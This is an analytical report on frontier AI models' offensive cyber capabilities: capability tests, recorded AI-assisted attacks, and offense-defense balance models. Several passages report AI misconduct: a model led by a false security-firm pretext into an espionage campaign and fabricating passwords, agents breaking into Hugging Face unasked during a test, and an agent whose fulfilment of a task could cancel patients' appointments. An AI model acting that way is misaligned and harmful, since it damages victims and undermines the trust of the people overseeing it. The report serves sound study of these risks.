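Anthropic's statement is a company's account of its own training. The word "explicitly" matters because a model that learns from large amounts of public text and code has presumably seen many security advisories and fixes, and some published exploits. The statement is good evidence that a developer can produce strong cyber skill without aiming for it, but it does not establish that a model would acquire the skill from material that never mentioned security.

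Meserole's testimony offers some outside support for the idea that cyber skill grows out of programming skill. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the top score on a standard programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. Meserole argues that cyber skill has followed a similarly steady trend. This is what we would expect if one skill grows out of the other, but the two could also rise together for other reasons, such as more security training.

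Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, call Mythos Preview's exploit writing a "step-change". Steady progress in general skill can produce such a jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 60%. A developer who improves a model's programming skill should therefore expect its cyber skill to improve too, perhaps abruptly, and has to test the trained model to find out by how much.

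## What current models can do in cyber operations

Researchers test a model's cyber skills with hacking puzzles, real flaws in published software, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the model has to break into. These tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack a target that usually has no active defenders. Only records of real attacks can show whether criminals have used such skills and what they gained.

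### Puzzles

A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking puzzle built around a small system with a deliberate weakness and a secret piece of text behind it. The model passes if it retrieves the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has 96 of these tasks, covering skills such as breaking into websites and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest tasks suit someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require ten or more years of experience.

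Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Expert tasks are scarce, though, making up only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

A puzzle tests one skill at a time and is guaranteed to contain a weakness. A real attacker has no such guarantee and, as AISI points out, must link dozens of steps across many machines.

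Puzzles give some idea of what a beginner could achieve. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of work at RAND, an American research organisation. In the first, people tried a set of puzzles with help from 2025 language models. They generally struggled, the help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. In the second, the researchers gave the same puzzles to Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

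If beginners can supply that little guidance, agents have sharply raised their chance of success, q in the formula for misuse. But the second round tested the agent itself, and someone with no training might still choose a hopeless target or fail to recognise a false result.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests use flaws that people have found in real programs. Epoch AI describes several of these tests in its June 2026 review of the evidence on Mythos Preview. One test, CyberGym, contains 1,507 old flaws. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, since otherwise the model may have triggered a different flaw.

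Making a program crash falls far short of breaking into a system, so two newer tests require more than a crash. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, and it gets all 16 if it can make V8 run any code it chooses. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws and gives no partial credit, but it turns off the standard protections that ExploitBench leaves on.

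OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench. A post by the company noze, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores only 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, along with their fixes and perhaps some exploits. The newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, the 39.0% score is the better guide to how the model would do on newly announced flaws.

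noze gives its ExploitGym score as 42.4%, which is better than it looks. The makers of ExploitGym told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full takeover at all. If OpenAI used the same version of the test, its model exploited roughly two thirds of those that anyone could.

In all three of these tests, the model is given a description of the flaw, so it doesn't have to find it. CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it, withholds both the description and the source code, but it covers only 34 web applications. In Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, models have to find and exploit flaws in 405 small programs that handle cryptocurrency, and Mythos Preview succeeded with every one it was tested on. But thieves had already exploited all 405 between 2020 and 2025, so training data may have helped here too. None of these programs sits inside a company network, where an attacker would have to get through other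 machines and could set off alarms.

### The Last Ones

In a cyber range, an AI agent gets a connection to a simulated network and a goal, and has to plan and carry out the whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. Getting from initial reconnaissance to full control takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

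Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens might do better.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached those systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

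Both ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was given access.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, to test whether a model can find its own way through a carefully designed company network with no planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Building it took five months (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

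The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that checks the machines for signs of attack. The models started without a password. They had to gain administrator control of the research section, and AISI gave them no hints about how.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
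|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out the kind of luck that might have explained 3 out of 10, but they don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

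The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their scores. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with the models' safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The results therefore describe the capabilities an attacker might have after stealing the models or defeating those safeguards, and the paper warns that they do not describe the models as the public uses them.

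The range also had no security team, human or AI, to follow up on what its automated detection software found. The better model's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given an alert team plenty of time to notice the intruder and cut it off.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected services inside the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge. The test is therefore weaker evidence than AISI intended of whether the models could have got through the outer defences. However, real administrators also misconfigure routers, and nobody had planted this mistake for the models to find.

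Zorz lists further limits. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the last few months of security updates. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. It is hard to tell whether these last differences made the attack easier or harder, since users and forgotten systems often give an attacker an easy way in. AISI also thinks the models would do better with more money, better scaffolding or a person steering them, and it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

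Another outside test suggests that the missing defenders matter a great deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 94% and 85% for the older one. They scored about the same on evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra could therefore beat a range that its predecessor could not, without being noticeably better at hiding. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

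A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is fair evidence for the part of that rating about new attacks, if a network without responders counts as hardened. A simulation cannot establish anything about many real critical systems.

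### How fast the tasks get longer

AISI also tracks how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. It sets a success rate of 80% and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes on this measure. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the leading models was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the figure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

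These estimates come from the puzzles, which are becoming too easy for the best models. The longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the results don't show the limit of what it can do. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.

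The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when each model was left out in turn. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate and ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Results from the evaluator METR imply 4.2 months for ordinary programming tasks. A range of four to six months is better supported than any one of these figures.

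Zero Energy cannot yet be placed on this scale because its 15.4 hours is the time the model took. A person might have needed far more time or, conceivably, less.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Most of the benchmarks described so far test exploitation and not the finding of flaws. Epoch AI's review therefore asked about each skill separately.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some comparisons had shown the two models to be about equal, as sceptics argued, but these used either an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April, or benchmarks on which both models scored too close to the maximum for a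 gap to show.

The index is mostly about attack. Only one of its benchmarks, in which models write rules for detecting intruders, explicitly measures defence.

Models' ability to find flaws is harder to assess, because by June the best models scored close to the maximum on every suitable benchmark. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview had become available to some of the organisations.

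That jump could reflect a better model or much more searching. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model, offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The security start-up AISLE says that even small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples. But recognising a flaw in code already singled out may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this is only modest evidence that the jump came from more searching.

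Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then flagged five problems: one real but minor vulnerability and four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. A neglected program such as the clinics' booking system would be a very different test.

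Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real and that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. It suspects that the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it produces fewer false alarms and more accurately identifies which flaws are serious. That could still matter a good deal, since people have to check each report.

### Recorded attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost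 entirely by AI.

The attackers had hidden their intent by telling the model that it was working for a security firm and testing defences. The model also sometimes made up results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

The figure of 80 to 90% is the company's own estimate of how much of the work the model did. The campaign is good evidence that a model can carry out most of an attack. It does not establish that the victims lost more than they would have to a human team, since a state could have hired people to do the same work.

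In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack. That finding needs updating because in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, though nobody had told them to attack it. Booz Allen describes a deliberate case, writing that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had "reportedly deployed autonomous capabilities" against several government organisations in an Asian country. This evidence is thin because it is second-hand and doesn't specify how much people did. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it sells cyber services to the American government and argues in the same report for faster spending on them.

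The evidence on more ordinary attacks is better. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers take software that security testers wrote to run agents and connect it to cheap open models, or to leading models through illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

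The NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit is new, and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker lacked before. The agents are faster and cheaper than people and search more thoroughly, so a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The NCSC likewise says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals much the same.

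This is very different from Zero Energy, where models devised new techniques against a well-built network. Part of the difference may be that attackers get access to the newest capabilities late. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models on AISI's tests, and the leading companies' safeguards stop at least some attackers from using anything newer. Attackers may also not need more skill while so many organisations neglect basic security. The NCSC believes that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

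Records of attacks are also biased towards clumsy ones. The NCSC says that these agents are noisy on a network and so easy to detect, but that future versions may be stealthier. A stealthy attack with a better model might not be in anyone's records yet. The attacks seen so far are therefore a lower limit on what criminals do with AI, while test results with the safeguards off are closer to an upper limit on what they could do with the same models unaided.

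Even when investigators know a lot about an attack, they may disagree about how much AI mattered. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

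In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal points out that the AI tool used in the theft was Binance's own. He considers this the only novelty and thinks the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the $6.3 billion loss reflects a risk of wider use, because a company that connects an AI tool to its systems gives attackers one more thing to hijack. The figure would not measure how much models' hacking skill can help thieves. How much of the loss to attribute to AI would then depend on whether thieves with months to prepare could have got in some other way.

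## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The models that broke into AISI's simulated company could also help the maker of the clinics' booking program look for flaws in it. Better models help both attackers and defenders look for flaws, so nobody can tell from attack scores alone which side gains more.

### What the balance measures

The attack-defence balance is how much a given effort or technology helps attackers compared with defenders. The idea comes from the study of war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described the balance both as what a dollar buys the attacker compared with the defender and as the advantage of moving first. Most later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, have concentrated on the spending comparison.

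Some scholars express the balance between attack and defense as a fixed ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which is often wrong. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. An invader can go around a wall that covers half the border but not around one that covers all of it, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value. The balance can therefore shift merely because both sides do more of the same thing. Better AI models have this effect if they let each side find more software flaws for the same money.

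*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) considers what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. Its main example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. According to *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton's summary of the work for the Belfer Center, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. To sabotage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to learn exactly how the plant ran them, which is knowledge that generally isn't stored on computers. Yet the nuclear programme mattered so much to both governments and to Iran that the expense still seemed worthwhile to each side.

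Slayton concludes that it makes sense to discuss the offense-defense balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reaches a similar view. It points out that writers use the term for different things, including the damage attacks do, how hard they are to carry out and the risk of conflict, and that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. For general-purpose models, the operation with the most theory and evidence is the race to find software flaws.

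### Few flaws or many

Garfinkel and Dafoe model this race with a fixed stock of flaws. Suppose that the booking program contains F flaws, of which the thief finds T in a year and the program's maker finds M. Both search at random, and neither knows what the other has found. The thief gains a zero-day from each flaw that the maker has missed. Since the maker misses a share (F − M) / F of all the flaws, the thief can expect

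zero-days = T × (F − M) / F

The table applies this formula to a program with few flaws and one with many, when both sides are equally good at searching.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days if the program has 20 flaws | Zero-days if it has 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 19.8 |

If there are 20 flaws, extra effort by both sides helps the thief until each side finds 10. Beyond that point, the maker has already found most of the flaws the thief finds, and once the maker finds all 20, the thief has none left to use. With 2,000 flaws, extra effort helps the thief until each side finds 1,000. When each side finds far fewer than that, doubling the effort on both sides nearly doubles the number of zero-days.

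Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment to favour attackers at first and defenders later, wherever defenders can eventually cover every way in. They doubt that defenders can do this against missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, then on average two out of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors and 20 out of 100 get past 100, so more effort on both sides helps the attacker. The same may be true of fraudulent letters, since a filter that stops 80% of them lets more through when criminals send more.

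The pattern for software still holds under some changes to the assumptions, such as letting each extra hour of search find less than the last. Defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, because a flaw that both have found doesn't count as a zero-day. This overlap might be more common when attackers and defenders use similar AI tools.

Whether real programs have few flaws or many is disputed. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches barely weaken attackers. That would be true of a program with thousands of flaws. curl may have very few, since Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in it.

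The stock of flaws can also grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with less advanced security, cites one scholar's forecast that AI will lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Defenders reach the favourable end of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

### The delay before a fix protects anyone

In this formula, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the maker finds it, but in practice the thief may find it too before the clinics install a fix.

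Suppose the program has 20 flaws, and the thief and the maker start searching on the same day with equally good models. Each needs the same length of time to find all 20, and finds each flaw at a random moment during that time. The table gives the average results for different search times and delays.

| Time to find all 20 flaws | Delay from discovery to installed fix | Flaws the thief finds before the fix is in place | Average time the thief can use a flaw, over all 20 |
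|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 10 | 2 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 14 | Nearly 4 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 20 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 1 week | 14 | 9 days |

Even with no delay, the thief finds 10 of the 20 flaws before the maker does. A three-month delay raises the number to about 14, because the thief has time to find some of the flaws that the maker found first. If both sides then get a model that finds every flaw in a month, but the clinics' delay stays the same, the thief finds all 20 in time, even though neither side has become better than the other at searching.

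The thief has slightly less time to use each flaw, because the maker is quicker too. That helps the clinics a little against a spy who needs months inside a network, but hardly at all against a thief who copies the records in one night. The clinics gain much more if they speed up as well. If they cut their delay to a week, the thief still finds about 14 flaws in time but can use each one for only nine days on average.

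Short windows may also deter attackers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of testing and repair before the attacker chooses how hard to search. In this model, an exploit may not be worth pursuing if the defender is likely to find the flaw first or repair it soon after a break-in.

In practice, flaws often go unfixed for a long time. Mosk cites research which found that flaws attackers were already using went unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 after someone detected the attack. Less urgent reports take longer. Before they had Mythos Preview, the large American firms in Mosk's study fixed only 28% of flaws within 90 days of a report from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' findings. Their customers then still had to install the fixes.

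Faster patching isn't always enough, however. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a system in which attacks grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20. Defenders stay ahead, and the expected total is 34 exploits. When both sides' capabilities double, the rates become 0.55 for attacks, 0.50 for discovery and 1.20 for patching. Patching keeps up easily, but attacks grow faster than defenders discover flaws, and the expected number of exploits has no upper limit. This is a worked example, not a measurement of any real network, and it proves only that equal improvements on both sides can make a stable system unstable.

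### When shared knowledge helps defenders

Defenders can fix only the weaknesses they know about, but telling every defender about a weakness usually means telling attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain most when a good remedy exists and they can get it cheaply to everyone who needs it.

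Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help.

Locks are a harder case. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing the locks building by building.

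Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble the lock problem, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

The booking program's maker can write the fix quickly, but 3,000 clinics may each have to install it. AI models may also let more attackers gain from publication, since someone who could never have turned an advisory into an exploit may manage it with a model's help.

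### The case for attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He points out that attackers usually know when they have succeeded, because their exploit works or their malware makes contact from inside the victim's network. An AI agent can therefore try one method after another until it gets that signal. Defenders often have no such signal. After a quiet month, for example, a clinic cannot easily tell whether its new security settings kept a thief out or nobody tried to get in.

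Chismon also points out that a failed attack may do the attacker little harm, while a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that people are using. A patch can bring down the connection that staff use to work from home, and a new firewall rule can block something the business needs. If a defensive agent cut the clinics off from their pharmacies, patients would be no better off than after an attack. Chismon writes that some company directors would see little difference either. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

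This would explain why clinics might still take a long time to install a fix even as models improve. Defenders also have more to coordinate. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing vulnerability usually takes less planning than defending everything.

Chismon doesn't present the problem as permanent. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisages agents that could do this without necessarily needing a person to intervene. For now, Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC advises judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability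 and reversibility.

The argument is more convincing for organisations that run software than for companies that write it. A programmer who adds the missing check can clearly see that it works, because changing 4127 to 4128 no longer opens another patient's record. The programmer can also test the change on a copy of the program before any clinic depends on it.

### The case for defenders

The company that makes a program has advantages over outside attackers. It has the source code, the text its programmers wrote, while someone attacking a closed program has to work from the finished product. After release, the company can also write one fix for all its customers. In a summary for the Belfer Center, Slayton notes that defenders have complete access to their own systems, while attackers have more limited access, and attributes much of the attackers' apparent advantage to poor management by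 defenders.

The company can also look for flaws before it sells the program, when no customer has to install a fix. Better models make this far more valuable. Suppose the company sets aside a month for the search. A model that needs a year to find all 20 flaws would catch one or two in that time, while a model that needs only a month would catch them all before the program reaches the clinics.

Defenders can also use AI to harden systems and detect threats, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which draws on joint work with the NCSC.

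These advantages shrink for open-source software, because attackers can read the same code. They also do little for programs that people already use but nobody maintains.

### What Project Glasswing changed

Project Glasswing gave some defenders an early start. Its twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source software. Many had the model for several weeks before the launch on 7 April 2026. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's terms excluded Russian and Chinese firms.

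That exclusion let Mosk estimate how access affected the number of vulnerabilities firms published. Mosk counted the vulnerabilities published each month by the twelve launch partners and IBM, from six months before the launch to six months after it, and compared them with those published by 267 Chinese firms. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth is the effect of access. Adding Russian firms to the comparison hardly changed the result because they had published so few vulnerabilities in the international system.

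Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Each had published an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month, and access added about 36. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The firms' own security teams found about four of the published flaws per firm per month before access and 32 afterwards. The firms were probably not just publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a reference number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

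This supports the case for defenders and counts against part of Chismon's argument. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, including missing checks like the one in the booking program, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that crash a program. If AI helped defenders only where success is easy to check, most of the increase should have been in flaws that crash a program.

Repairs did not slow either. The firms fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before or faster, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also kept up. But these figures include only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Anthropic says its partners identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies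 only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so a large backlog may be waiting for repair.

It is uncertain how much of the increase Mythos Preview caused. Anthropic chose big firms whose software is widely used. The Chinese firms are smaller, and Chinese rules require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limit what they may share with foreign organisations. Mosk found no sign that disclosure practice in China changed around the launch, and found no effect when testing a made-up launch date a year earlier. But in a comparison with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the estimate was less certain. That comparison ended in May, before any of those firms could have gained access through the expansion, so it leaves out the later months, when the effect was larger.

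Independent researchers, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws to software companies, had no access to the model and now had to compete with the companies' own AI-assisted searches. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Some of the decline may have continued a trend that began before the launch. If the rest was a response to Glasswing, companies without the model gained help from the researchers it displaced.

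### What attackers did with the extra disclosures

Mosk found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure, even though more disclosures could have helped criminals, who also read the advisories. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share fell by about two thirds from 1.4%.

The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change when Mosk compared the firms with the 26 large companies, so the lower share does not show that defenders were beating attackers to the flaws. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If companies then disclose 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6%. Mosk attributes the lower share to this kind of dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

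The extra disclosures therefore gave attackers no visible help in the first few months. However, attackers exploited only about 6.5 of the firms' newly disclosed vulnerabilities a month within three months of publication, which is too few to rule out a moderate change. Compared with the large firms outside China, public exploit code increased roughly in line with disclosures. That is a warning sign, because it gave attackers more ready-made methods to choose from.

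Attackers seem not to have been using the extra flaws. This fits Rescorla's argument about programs with many flaws, where attackers and defenders can search the same code and mostly find different ones. Repairing the extra flaws may still prevent future attacks, but the benefit would probably take time to appear because, before the launch, attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used in these months.

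Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so the study cannot show who gains when both sides have the same model. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the makers always benefit when they find more flaws and the thief's search does not improve, as happened in this project. The study also cannot test Chismon's concern about live systems, because Mosk observes when companies publish fixes but not whether or when users install them.

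### Attack volumes in late 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But on 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The NCSC has since described the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September. The total number of attacks may not have risen as much, because some criminals may have switched from older tools to agents. It is impossible to tell how many of the AI-assisted attacks are additional without a count of all attacks that uses the same method before and after the rise began.

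Public records of attacks can also lag far behind the attacks themselves. For exploited flaws in the Chinese products in Mosk's data, the first public evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after the flaw was disclosed. For the firms with access to Mythos Preview, the median was zero days, because attackers were already using more than half of the exploited flaws when the firms disclosed them. Attacks in late 2026 on less closely watched products may therefore not appear in the records until well into 2027.

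### Who is left exposed

Small organisations benefit from other companies' security work, but only for the software they share with those companies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the examples of people who use Apple's devices and companies that run their services on Google's infrastructure. Such customers often also have homegrown software and unusual systems, which they must invest in securing themselves. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in its software, a clinic's laptops that run that software become safer. But the clinic's booking program gets no safer unless its maker or an outside researcher looks for flaws in it.

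Old systems are at risk even when someone knows how to fix them. The maker may have gone out of business, or a clinic may fear that an update will break a machine it cannot replace. Cheap connected devices can endanger other people as well as their owners. Most of the exploited Chinese vulnerabilities in Mosk's data were in products such as routers and cameras, which attackers use in large networks of infected devices.

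Firms without access to the best models can fall behind through no fault of their own. The Chinese firms in the study had domestic models, but these were weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. The firms' customers bear some of the risk, wherever they live. Corsi and colleagues argue more broadly that communities with little technical expertise or poor internet connections may be unable to use AI for defence at all.

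### The growing value of a head start

Jervis's other measure, the advantage of moving first, explains how the stakes can rise even when a technology favours neither side. In the example of the program with 20 flaws, suppose that fixes protect the clinics as soon as the maker finds a flaw. The thief and the maker have equally good models, but one starts searching a month before the other.

If a full search takes a year, starting early matters only a little. Of the 20 flaws, the thief finds an average of 11.6 first when the thief starts early and 8.4 when the maker does. If a full search takes a month, the thief finds all 20 first when the thief starts early and none when the maker does.

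If each side were equally likely to start first, the thief could expect 10 flaws with either the slow models or the fast ones. But the gap between the good outcome and the bad one grows from 3.2 flaws with the slow models to 20 with the fast ones.

The firms in Project Glasswing started before most attackers had a comparable model. Because the best open-weight models lag some months behind, they have some time to find flaws, fix them and persuade customers to install the fixes. If nobody checks the clinics' booking program for flaws until criminals have a model that can find them, the thief will start first.

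## Harm from a capable agent that nobody meant to misuse

The flaw in the booking program can hurt patients even if no thief looks for it. Suppose a clinic manager tells an agent to find appointments this week for 40 patients. The diary is full, and the manager forgot to say what to do in that case. The agent has an ordinary patient login, and each patient's page has a button for cancelling that patient's appointments.

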